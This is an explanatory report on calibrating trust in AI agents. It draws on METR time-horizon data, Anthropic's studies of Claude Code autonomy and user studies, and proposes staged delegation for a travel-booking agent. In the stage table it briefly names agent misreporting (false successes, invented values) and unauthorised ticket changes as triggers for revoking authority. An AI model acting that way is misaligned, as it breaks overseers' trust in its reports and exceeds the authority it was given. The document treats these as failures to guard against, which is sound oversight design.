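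METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more, and considers values above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts the 80% horizon at just over three hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at four. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% thus shortens the tasks the model can be expected to complete by a factor of at least four.

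An 80% success rate means one failure in five, whereas the example above assumed one in twenty. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Even the 50% horizon is uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

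Tasks of the same length can also have very different success rates, which an average doesn't show. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who needs the same job done every week might therefore see it succeed every time or never. Running the agent again would help only on tasks with mixed results.

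Office work differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained, can be scored by software, and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also stresses that very few of the tasks penalize mistakes, as METR acknowledges. An agent that writes a faulty program can usually try again, but one that gives up the employee's old ticket too early may not get it back.

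Figures from inside AI companies are much lower than estimates based on METR's trend. Naam reports that agents succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's testers are new to each task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that this difference can't explain the whole gap, because the estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times the companies' figures.

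METR updated its measurements in November with a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The update also adds open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A longer horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can judge which of three flights the employee would like best.

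### How people extend trust in practice

People who keep using an agent tend to give it more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other companies' agents that run on Claude. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

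Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work), compared with 5% for people who had used it for about ten sessions. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so better models are unlikely to be the only reason for it.

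Anthropic concludes that experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but watch the work and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of watching. Users supplied missing context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without reading what it did. The people who reached 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Some of the change may come from people adjusting their settings, since Claude Code required approval for every action by default.

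The study measures reliance, but it can't show whether users relied on the agents too much or too little. That would require comparing users' decisions with the quality of the work they let through. Software is also easy to test, and Anthropic expects trust to develop more slowly in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, though it also had no access to reviews that took place later in a customer's own systems. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

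Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, while even very long turns lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic concedes that these figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures human working time and the other the agent's running time. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to hand over a task unless failures do little harm or are easy to spot. Anthropic's internal data are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

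In a newer study, Anthropic examined about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people, up to April 2026, to see whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. The study includes users who are more like the employee, but it still covers only one programming tool. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default in Claude Code, so the share of sessions without manual approval is now an even weaker measure of how much people trust it.

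Beginners outside programming had a different experience. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who had never used an agent try Manus or OpenAI's Operator, two agents that can control a computer. Participants had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday or making slides, and thought aloud as they worked.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Some blamed their own computer. Participants still liked both agents even when tasks failed, and gave Operator an average of 88.8 out of 100 for holiday planning on a standard usability scale. A headless agent doesn't show its work on a screen as these agents did, so a beginner might find it even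 harder to notice that it has stopped.

Participants were more careful about handing over access. One didn't want to give the agent a Google account, and another lost trust because the agent never asked what kind of hotel room she wanted. A third would first plan a trip by hand and then compare the results. That is a good way to judge how much to trust the agent, though it saves no time on the first few trips. The tasks were simple, and some of the enthusiasm may have been due to novelty. The study has no comparison group, so it identifies problems without showing how common they are.

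He et al. measured trust calibration in four groups with different powers to correct the agent. After planning and again after execution, participants said whether they trusted the agent to produce a correct result. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted correct work or distrusted incorrect work.

| What participants judged | Share with calibrated trust |
|---|---|
| Plans for the three tasks where the agent's plan was correct | 75–97%, depending on task and group |
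| Plans for the three tasks where it was flawed | 3–27% |
| All plans | 50% |
| All results | 64% |

Half of the agent's plans were correct, so a person who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored about 50%. Distrust also led to errors. In an alarm-setting task, the agent's original plan was correct and led to a correct result 95% of the time. When people could edit the plan but not the actions that followed, this fell to 75%.

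Participants with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more, but their trust in its results was slightly less well calibrated (correlation −0.20). This correlation is weak and relies on self-rated experience, but it is a reason to doubt that the growing freedom given to agents in Anthropic's data comes from better judgment.

### Widening authority in stages

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has and needn't let it grow with the agent's capability. An employer can do the same by starting with a narrow delegation envelope and widening it as evidence comes in. For the travel agent, there could be four stages:

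| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage | Events that should reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read bookings and the travel policy, search fares | It finds the right trip, and its reports match the airline's records | It reports a value that no tool returned, or reads data the task doesn't need |
| Drafts | Hold a seat and prepare a change for approval | 36 drafts in a row without a serious error | A draft for the wrong trip, or a false success |
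| Small limits | Change domestic tickets in the same cabin for up to $50 more | No unexplained changes in the records, successful test repairs, and a check that catches well over 35% of planted errors | A change nobody authorised, a failed repair, or too many missed planted errors |
| Wider authority | Make the same changes for up to $200 more | Regular tests to keep this authority | Any of the above, or a new model, API or policy |

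The figure of 36 drafts comes from the delegation rule. If the check catches 60% of errors, delegating breaks even at an error rate of about 8.1%. An agent with that error rate would produce 36 correct drafts in a row less than 5% of the time, so a run of 36 is fairly good evidence that an agent's error rate is below 8.1%.

The agent needs a longer run of correct drafts if the check is worse or the possible loss is larger. If the check catches 20% of errors, the break-even error rate is about 4.1% and the agent needs 73 correct drafts. If the check catches 60% but a missed error would cost $2,000 instead of $400, the agent needs 183. Small limits are a sensible intermediate stage because they keep the possible loss in proportion to the evidence.

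These numbers assume that the drafts resemble future trips and that somebody compares each draft with the airline's records, since an unnoticed error counts as a success. A run of this length is also too short to show that the risk of a disaster is below 1 in 10,000. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 30,000 tasks without a disaster.

Reversing a handover should be automatic. If the agent changes a ticket without authority, the employer's gateway can within seconds limit it to drafting changes again, whereas a manager who has seen it do well for months may dismiss the incident as a fluke.

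The stages are a reasonable design, but no trial seems to have compared them with giving an agent full authority at once. Some of the stages already exist in products. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents the automated check as a middle path between skipping permissions altogether and approving every file change and command.

### What a good record is worth

The case for letting an agent earn wider authority is that only its record shows how often it makes mistakes on the employer's own tasks. METR's time horizons are measured on other tasks, and a vendor's demonstration shows tasks the vendor chose. If a good record didn't widen the agent's authority, the employee would still have to approve every seat hold after a thousand correct ones. She would probably have stopped reading the requests long before then, and the employer would be paying her for a check that caught almost nothing.

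The main objection is that an agent's success can make people check its work less carefully, as well as providing evidence that it is reliable. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 5% to 3%, but its good record makes the employee careless and she catches 20% of errors instead of 60%. The expected loss from missed errors then rises from $8 to $9.60 per task. Anthropic's paid testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which suggests that such a decline is realistic, though the cause could be fatigue rather than trust.

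An agent's record can also be narrow. A hundred correct changes to trips between Barcelona and Madrid are little evidence that it can handle a trip that needs a visa and two connections. If no supplier ever sent the agent a malicious email, its record doesn't show how it would respond to one. An agent that has never spent more than $50 hasn't shown how it chooses among more expensive tickets.

An agent with a good track record should get more authority only for the kind of task on which it earned that record. The record may also justify fewer approval requests, provided the employer keeps the software checks and continues to plant errors. The software checks compare records as reliably after the thousandth rebooking as after the first, whereas people can become complacent.

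Model updates are the hardest case, since the agent can change overnight while its name and permissions stay the same. Shome and colleagues cite research showing that updates can disrupt users' understanding of what a system does. A new model may make fewer errors overall but fail on trips the old one handled well, and the employee would have no reason to watch for those failures. The employer can test the new model on copies of past requests, using saved fares and no access to live bookings. It can then compare the model's choices with the tickets that turned out to be right. If the model does well on enough requests, it can start with small limits instead of going back to read-only access.
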